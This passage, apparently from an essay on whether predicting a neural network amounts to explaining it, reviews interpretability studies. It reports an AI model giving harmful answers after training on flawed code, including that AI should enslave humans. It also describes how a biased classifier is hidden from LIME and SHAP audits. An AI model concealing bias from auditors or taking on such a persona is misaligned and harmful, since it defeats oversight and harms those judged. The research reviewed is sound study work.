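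### How stable the scores are

By 2026 researchers used these scores widely to compare different designs of sparse autoencoder. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether the scores are steady enough for that. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models several times, changing one part of the procedure each time, and measured how far each feature kept its score:

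reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If features differ from each other with a variance of 0.01, and one feature's score varies between runs with a variance of 0.03, the reliability is 0.25. They class anything below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for the smaller model, Pythia-160M:

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
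|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The random choice of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable method overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because fuzzing scores changed even when a description was only reworded. But detection is only relatively stable. With a different random choice of examples, the ten or twenty features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous top features about as much as expected by chance, or less. Averages over many features were much steadier. For example, mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

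The design of the autoencoder accounted for little of the variation. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59 per cent and the design for less than 7 per cent. Some of the low reliability could arise because the features' true scores are close together, so a little noise reorders them. A feature may also behave differently on computer code than on encyclopedia articles. Neither point helps a researcher judge from one run whether a particular description is good.

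Human raters are expensive and do not remove the noise either. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) describes a plan for a study with three raters for each of 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per description. The expected error in the estimated correlation was still 20 to 25 per cent. At that price, rating one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $675,000.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

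A stable score could still measure the wrong thing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by comparing Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions whose trained weights had been replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal signals of both, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection.

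In many settings, the trained and random networks had similar scores. In the largest model, their fuzzing scores overlapped across layers, but in the smaller models the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network random noise in place of each word, with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and its features scored close to chance.

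The control helps to show that the descriptions were picking up a link between words and signals. A random network still turns the same word into a similar signal whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on, say, the word "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" is then true and predicts the feature very well. Fresh noise removes the link, so nothing in the text predicts the feature.

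Heap and colleagues found a difference that did not show up in the scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random networks they stayed simple throughout.

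Whether predicting a feature is enough to explain it depends on what the description is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain when a feature is active, the description of the random network's feature does so as well as any other and deserves its good score. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might be giving a faithful interpretation of the simple computation that a random network performs. But researchers usually want to know what a network has learned and how it uses it. A random network has learned nothing, so a score that it can match is no evidence of what a trained network has learned. A description can therefore predict a feature without explaining the trained network, much as the barometer predicts the storm without explaining it.

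Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough, and they want researchers to report the score of a random network alongside it. The random network's score serves as a baseline, like the test without explanations in Hase and Bansal's design. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score may do better here, since it clearly distinguished a trained autoencoder from a random one. But the random autoencoder was applied to a trained network, so this result does not show whether the score would also distinguish a trained network from a random one.

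### People predicting units in image networks

Image-processing networks allow a more direct test with people, because researchers can show them what activates a unit instead of describing it. In feature visualization, a program generates a synthetic picture that activates part of the network as strongly as possible. The simplest alternative is to show existing photographs that activate it strongly.

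Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much synthetic pictures and photographs help people predict activations in a convolutional network, a common design for processing images. Guessing would have been right half of the time. People who saw synthetic pictures were right 82 per cent of the time (±4 points), and people who saw photographs were more accurate, faster and more confident. Photographs had the advantage in most layers, for experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly picked visualizations. When people saw only one picture, accuracy fell to 65 per cent with a synthetic picture and was again higher with a photograph.

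Synthetic pictures clearly help, so they contain information about the network. But the photographs are only a sample of cases, like the records of heated metal in Scheffler's objection to Hempel. A person who sees several photographs of dogs' heads can expect the next dog's head to activate the unit without knowing whether the unit responds to the ears, the fur or the snout. The synthetic picture is an attempt to isolate the feature the unit responds to, yet it helped less than the photographs. Photographs may help more because they look more like the images people have to judge, and the scores alone don't show whether this is the reason or whether photographs give people a better understanding of the unit.

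### Proving what a small network will do

The Compact Proofs method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend needs no reader, because it turns an account of a network into a proof of the network's minimum accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested it on small single-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) that must output the largest of K numbers in a list.

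Suppose a network has to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy but wouldn't show how it works. If researchers have worked out that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most, they can instead check about 2,000 pairs, each made up of a possible largest number and a smaller one. For each pair, they calculate from the weights whether the smaller number could ever draw enough attention to make the answer wrong.

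If these calculations guarantee a correct answer whenever the largest number exceeds every different number in the list by at least 2, the guarantee covers 63⁴ + 1 lists. The accuracy must then be at least

(63⁴ + 1) / 64⁴ ≈ 0.94

If they guarantee it only for differences of 3 or more, the bound drops to 0.88. The network has not changed and may be right on every list, but the account now leaves more of its behaviour unexplained. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an account is. They also found preliminary evidence that understanding more of the mechanism makes the proofs shorter.

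This test comes closest to Hempel's deduction. The weights supply the particular facts, the conclusion follows by logic alone, and the result covers lists that nobody has tried. But running the network on every list is also a valid deduction from the weights, and it gives a better bound, so deduction cannot be what makes the shorter proof explanatory. The shorter proof is possible because the account identifies a regularity that covers millions of lists at once, which is close to the role Hempel gave to laws. However, the regularity belongs to one network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that current interpretability methods often neglect general principles about neural networks.

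The method has worked only on a toy task. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the network copies to its output, and their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. The main obstacle is small, unstructured errors in the weights, because a proof must allow for the worst case of each one. If ten parts of a calculation can each be off by 0.1 in either direction, the proof must allow for a total error of 1, although independent errors would typically add up to only about 0.3. In larger networks these allowances accumulate until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. That would move the proofs from Hempel's deductive model towards his statistical one, where the premises only make the conclusion probable.

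## Cases where predicting and explaining a network come apart

The proofs by Gross and colleagues combine a guarantee about a small network's answers with an account of how the network reaches them. For larger networks, researchers often have one without the other. A network they can explain but could not have predicted is a possible counterexample to Hempel's first sub-thesis, and one they can predict but not explain is a possible counterexample to his second.

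### Copies trained on a model's outputs

Suppose a rival company collects the bank's decisions on 100,000 applicants and trains its own network to reproduce them. The copy might match 98 per cent of the bank's later decisions, even though the rival has never seen the bank's model. The student networks that Pruthi and colleagues trained without explanations were copies of this kind. The copy predicts the bank's decisions without producing them, as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The rival also doesn't learn from it which details of an application mattered.

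Copying a simple model can reveal much more. The bank's model adds up weighted features, so if the bank publishes scores as well as decisions, the rival needs only four applicants. The first has no income, late payments or debts and scores 0, which gives the constant. The other three are the same except that one has $10,000 of income, one has a late payment and one has 10 points of debt. They score 2, −3 and −1, which gives the weights, so the rival now has the bank's own formula. In general, n + 1 well-chosen scores reveal a linear model with n features.

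A network trained to imitate another can match its outputs without working the same way inside, because very different weights can produce nearly the same outputs. The copy would also need explaining. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) reviews attempts to compress networks, including by training small ones to imitate large ones. Networks that recognize objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cannot readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which would take nearly 28 hours to read aloud at one per second.

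Páez could reply that a copy does provide understanding if it is simple enough to reason with. Arora and colleagues' linear imitation of BERT supports him, because it helped people change BERT's output. But two copies can match the bank equally well and differ completely in what a reader can learn from them, so accurate prediction is not what makes a copy explanatory. This counts against the second sub-thesis.

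### Models that forecast themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can forecast its own behaviour better than another model can. One question was what the second character of the model's reply would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions were whether the model would continue a sequence with an even number, or choose the option that brings more wealth. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

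Each model trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a rival model trained on the same number of examples of that behaviour. The test used new kinds of prompts.

| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent accuracy after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. The researchers also retrained GPT-4o to respond to ordinary prompts more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in self-prediction. Where its behaviour changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

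Binder and colleagues infer that models have some access to their own internal states. They conjecture that a model internally computes what it would write and then extracts the requested property. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they might write.

If the conjecture is right, the model forecasts its behaviour by partly running the process it is forecasting. It can answer "u" without having an explanation of why it would write "Fuji", just as someone may know that she would order coffee rather than tea and have no idea why. Hempel could reply that a bare forecast is not an argument, so the symmetry thesis doesn't cover it. This reply protects the second sub-thesis but doesn't help simulation tests, which score the forecast whether or not an argument comes with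 it.

Unlike in these results, Karvonen and colleagues' Llama model predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. They asked which changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction on a similar question, whether a model would abandon its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 76.5 per cent of the time. The advantage has therefore appeared mainly for details of short answers, and not for questions about what influences a model, which an explanation would have to answer.

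### Guessing where a model will succeed

People also predict what language models can do without being able to explain how the models work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such predictions. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its response to another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

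For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. When their estimates did change, the changes were consistent enough for BERT to predict them fairly well. People's expectations may come from experience with other people, since someone who can solve college physics problems can usually do school arithmetic. But after participants saw Llama 2 70B correctly answer a question about consumer spending, they became more confident that it could do a short arithmetic exercise, which it got wrong.

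Vafa and colleagues scored these expectations with a formula that can penalize misplaced confidence more heavily than misplaced doubt. Let b be a person's estimate that the model will be right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

score = Σ [y b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / Σ [y + α(1 − y)]

If α is 1, both kinds of mistake count equally. An α of 99 suits someone who would use the model only when at least 99 per cent sure of it.

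| Model | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Answering "50 per cent" to every question would score exactly 0.5 for any value of α. People's expectations of GPT-4 scored slightly better than this when mistakes carried little weight and clearly worse when they carried heavy weight. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, so 0.379 implies that people gave GPT-4 a roughly 60 per cent chance of answering those correctly.

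Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that size makes it worse, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the strictest setting. The scores also rely on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. People's guesses about the models are therefore a poor example of successful prediction. Even correct guesses would not explain a model's answers, because people base them on how abilities go together in humans.

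### Scaling laws

Developers can often forecast a language model's loss before they train it. The loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that come next in real text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of many models:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

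A strict follower of Hempel could accept this as an explanation, on the grounds that the loss follows from particular facts (the values of N and D) and a law (the formula). But the researchers chose the constants to fit earlier models, so the formula may only extend a pattern in past records, just as Scheffler's experimenters extended their records of heated metal. Whether the case refutes the second sub-thesis depends on whether such a formula counts as a law.

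The formula also doesn't explain why the loss falls in this way. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) suggests that networks learn separate skills, starting with the most commonly needed. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.3, then after a network has learned n skills, the total frequency of the remaining ones is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.3, so the loss follows a power law like the fitted one. This hypothesis would explain the pattern if networks do learn this way, but the formula forecasts the loss equally well whether or not they do.

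### A stand-in that hides a racist classifier

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered inputs to which LIME fits its simple stand-in model look unlike real ones. LIME adds random noise to every value, so an altered record might describe a defendant with 2.3 previous convictions. They used this to disguise a biased classifier f behind a harmless one, ψ:

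e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

In one experiment, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The classifier f labelled defendants high-risk if they were African American and low-risk if they were not. The classifier ψ relied on an invented feature unrelated to race. A separate program learned to tell real records from altered ones. The team reports that LIME and SHAP did not flag race as important for any defendant in the test. It found similar results with data on US communities and on German loan applicants. *SHLIME*, a method proposed in 2025, is meant to foil such attacks.

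LIME's stand-in predicts the disguised classifier well on altered records, because there the classifier uses the invented feature. It would fail on real defendants. If half of them have the invented feature, its predictions would match the race-based decisions only about half the time. A simulation test on real records would therefore show that the explanation is false, whereas a test on altered records could give it a high score. Hase and Bansal's program changed features of the income records at random, so their counterfactual test might have this problem. Mayne and colleagues' pairs of real records would be safer.

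The stand-in's predictions fail on the inputs that matter, so this case is weaker evidence against the second sub-thesis than it first seems. Stronger evidence would be a stand-in that, like the false rule that the bank refuses tenants, matches most real decisions through a correlated feature such as postcode.

### Protein structures without protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists tried for decades to work out the shape from the sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 network predicted shapes that overlapped with experimental ones by about 90 per cent on average. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Machine Learning*, point out that AlphaFold2 does not explain how proteins fold, and that its own workings also need explaining. They quote a protein scientist, Greg Bowman, who lists questions its predictions leave open, such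 as how folded proteins move and how to design drugs that switch them off.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Emily Sullivan argues that an opaque model can still help scientists understand a phenomenon if enough evidence links the two. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which people can use to understand cities without knowing how it was programmed. Boge and Mosig reply that AlphaFold2 learned from plenty of good evidence and still does not provide a mechanism. Their reply is convincing, because Schelling's model explains segregation through a simple rule about when people move house, and nobody knows of a comparable rule in AlphaFold2. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart take a middle position. They argue that AlphaFold2 can improve scientists' grasp of proteins as a subject without helping them understand why proteins fold as they do.

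*Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) describes a view on which AlphaFold2 lacks nothing essential. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims for theories that fit what we can observe, whether or not they truly describe what lies behind it. A network that accurately predicts the properties of molecules would achieve that aim, and an explanation would be a further answer that a scientist may want for some purpose. But this does not save the second sub-thesis, because van Fraassen distinguishes successful prediction from explanation.

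The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig retell, illustrates the practical harm of lacking an explanation. The British naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and from 1797 the navy gave its sailors a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing unpredictably for more than a century, because some suppliers boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and others replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. After researchers identified vitamin C as the active substance in 1933, they could explain these failures and manufacture the vitamin cheaply. The rule that lemons prevent scurvy had predicted well for fresh lemons, but people could not tell from it which changes would make it false.

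One way to fill the gap is to build a separate explanatory model that matches a network's predictions. Boge notes in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that physicists have begun to do this, for example by turning what a network has learned into a readable formula. But among several such models, the best predictor may not explain best.

### When better prediction means better explanation

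Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, studied this problem with ordinary statistical models. They generated 28,800 artificial data sets from causal processes that they had designed themselves, then fitted 60 models to each, or 1,728,000 in total. Each model estimated how strongly a treatment x affects an outcome y. Since Scholz and Bürkner knew the true effect, they could measure explanation by how close the estimate came to it. They measured prediction by the probability that a model gave to data it had not seen:

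predictive score = Σ log p(yᵢ | the data used for fitting)

A well-known problem shows why the two measures can diverge. Suppose a drug x has no effect on blood pressure y, but both the drug and high blood pressure cause headaches z:

z = x + y + u

The variables x, y and u are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the model leaves out headaches, its best forecast of a patient's blood pressure is the average, and the error variance is 1. If it includes them, the best forecast is (z − x)/2, and the error variance falls to 1/2. Including headaches improves the forecast but gives the drug a coefficient of −1/2, as if the drug lowered blood pressure. Statisticians call a variable like z, which is an effect of both x and y, a collider.

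Scholz and Bürkner compared only models that used the same variables but made different assumptions about the shape of the data. When those variables allowed an unbiased estimate of the effect, models that predicted better usually also came closer to the true effect. This held in 95 to 99 per cent of data sets for outcomes with only a lower limit, and in 63 to 94 per cent for outcomes with limits at both ends. When the variables did not allow an unbiased estimate, better prediction was a less reliable sign of a more accurate estimate. In some settings, models that predicted better were more likely to indicate an effect that did not exist.

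These results come from simulations with 100 observations per data set, not a proof, and they cover only one family of models. They support a restricted version of the second sub-thesis, in which good prediction indicates good explanation once researchers have the right causal structure. Researchers must learn that structure in some other way, such as by experiment. Simulation tests of interpretability often compare explanations that cite different causes, such as late payments in one and debt in the other. Scholz and Bürkner left out comparisons between models with different variables, so their result does not justify using prediction scores to choose between such explanations.

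### Knowing everything and predicting nothing

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher counted a full list of a network's weights as a D-N explanation because it determines the output for every input. Lillicrap and Kording note that engineers can inspect every weight and calculation in a network, yet nobody they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes the same situation, in which researchers know an artificial network's connections, activity, learning rule and all its training data, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand it.

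Lillicrap and Kording think that a network may be hard to explain because of what it has learned. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, and the visual world may be even harder to summarize. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. A network that has learned as much about thousands of objects may have no short explanation that preserves its accuracy. They allow that someone may still find a useful way to describe such networks.

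Cryptographic hash functions are an extreme case. A hash function turns any message into a code of fixed length, and its designers make the code as hard as possible to guess without doing the calculation. In SHA-256, a widely used hash function whose steps are all public, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can explain either code fully by listing the steps that produce it, but nobody knows a shorter way to predict a code than carrying out those steps. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff took almost 17 minutes to work through one of the function's 64 rounds with pencil and paper. At that speed, predicting one code would have taken him about 18 hours.

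The list of steps explains why "hello" produces this code and not another, because there is no further reason for the code. If the steps were not an explanation, nobody could explain the output of a function that everybody knows completely. Neural networks differ somewhat, because small changes to an input usually don't change the output. A partial explanation can therefore help a reader, as the self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study did.

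### Answers drawn at random

Language models usually choose their words at random, according to probabilities that the network calculates. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. Someone who knew everything about the network could do no better than predict "cat", and would be wrong four times in ten. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model's explanations can also vary between runs, so researchers should not judge an explanation's faithfulness from a single run.

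A fair test can score predicted probabilities instead of a single predicted answer. Binder and colleagues did this by comparing their models' forecasts with 20 real answers to each prompt. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" or "bat" 70 per cent of the time, and none of its other answers has "a" as the second character. The right forecast for that character is then "a" with a probability of 70 per cent. Training Llama to predict itself cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, where 0 is perfect.

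Hempel would deny that a probability of 10 per cent explains why the model wrote "bat", while Salmon would accept the network's probabilities as an explanation. But the answer is random in a weaker sense than radioactive decay is. A computer typically generates a number between 0 and 1 from a starting value called a seed, then writes "cat" if the number is below 0.6, "bear" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "bat" otherwise. If the number is 0.93, the answer is certain to be "bat", and anyone who knew the seed could have predicted it. This satisfies the first sub-thesis, though we learn nothing about the network from the number 0.93.

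### A result that surprised researchers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user did not know about. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. People the researchers surveyed before publishing did not foresee this result.

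Within months, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used sparse autoencoders to find a feature that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model give harmful answers, and suppressing it in a retrained model made such answers rarer. Training on flawed code had apparently strengthened a "toxic persona" that the model had learned from ordinary text.

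Wang and colleagues' explanation could have served as a prediction, even though it looks like the evolutionary explanations that Toulmin said could not. Anyone who had known about the feature, and about how flawed code affects it, would have had good reason to expect the result, just as an inspector could have found the cracks in the fallen bridge in time. Explanations are easy to produce in hindsight. If the model had only become worse at code, someone could have explained that by saying that narrow training has narrow effects. But Wang and colleagues' account does more than fit the known result, because they could use the feature to predict which other models would misbehave.

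### Explaining a network by its training

Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining a network by how it came about. A programmer can specify its architecture, learning rule and loss function in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn to understand. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this knowledge lets people make useful predictions and changes, although it does not reveal how the trained network recognizes a cat.

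The training images of the husky and wolf classifier explain why the network relies on snow, and they would let someone predict that it will often mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. They don't let anyone explain or predict the output for one particular photograph in which grass shows through the snow. The first sub-thesis therefore holds as long as the explanation and the prediction concern the same thing. Someone who knew all the images, their order and the network's starting weights would have enough information to determine each output, but the only known way to work out an output is to repeat the training.

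### Hempel's reply and the ideal reader

Hempel defended the first sub-thesis by arguing that someone who had known the facts and laws in the explanation could have predicted the event. This defence works differently across these cases.

| Case | What the forecaster lacks | Who could have made the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour after training on flawed code | Knowledge of the feature and of what strengthens it | A researcher with that knowledge |
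| A randomly chosen answer | The seed | A person or program that has the weights and the seed and can run the network |
| The full weights | The ability to do all the calculations | A computer, or a person with unlimited time and patience |
| A hash function | The same | The same |
| Training history | The ability to repeat the training | A developer with enough computing power |

Hempel's reply works for the flawed code, where the reader lacked facts, but not for the weights and the hash function, where the reader already has every fact. To save the thesis, Hempel would have to change the condition from "if the facts had been known" to "if the reader could work out everything that follows from them". He could defend this change, since his thesis concerns what the premises imply and not how quickly anyone can derive it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition Boge adopts, defines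 opacity relative to someone who is trying to know a process, so the weights need not be opaque to a reader who could work out all their consequences.

But testing explanations on an ideal reader would not help anyone choose between them. Such a reader could predict every output from the weights alone, so no explanation in words, features or rules could improve its predictions, and the test would rank the unreadable list of weights above them all. An explanation is useful to people partly because it spares them calculations they cannot do, and only a test with readers whose ability to calculate is limited can measure that.
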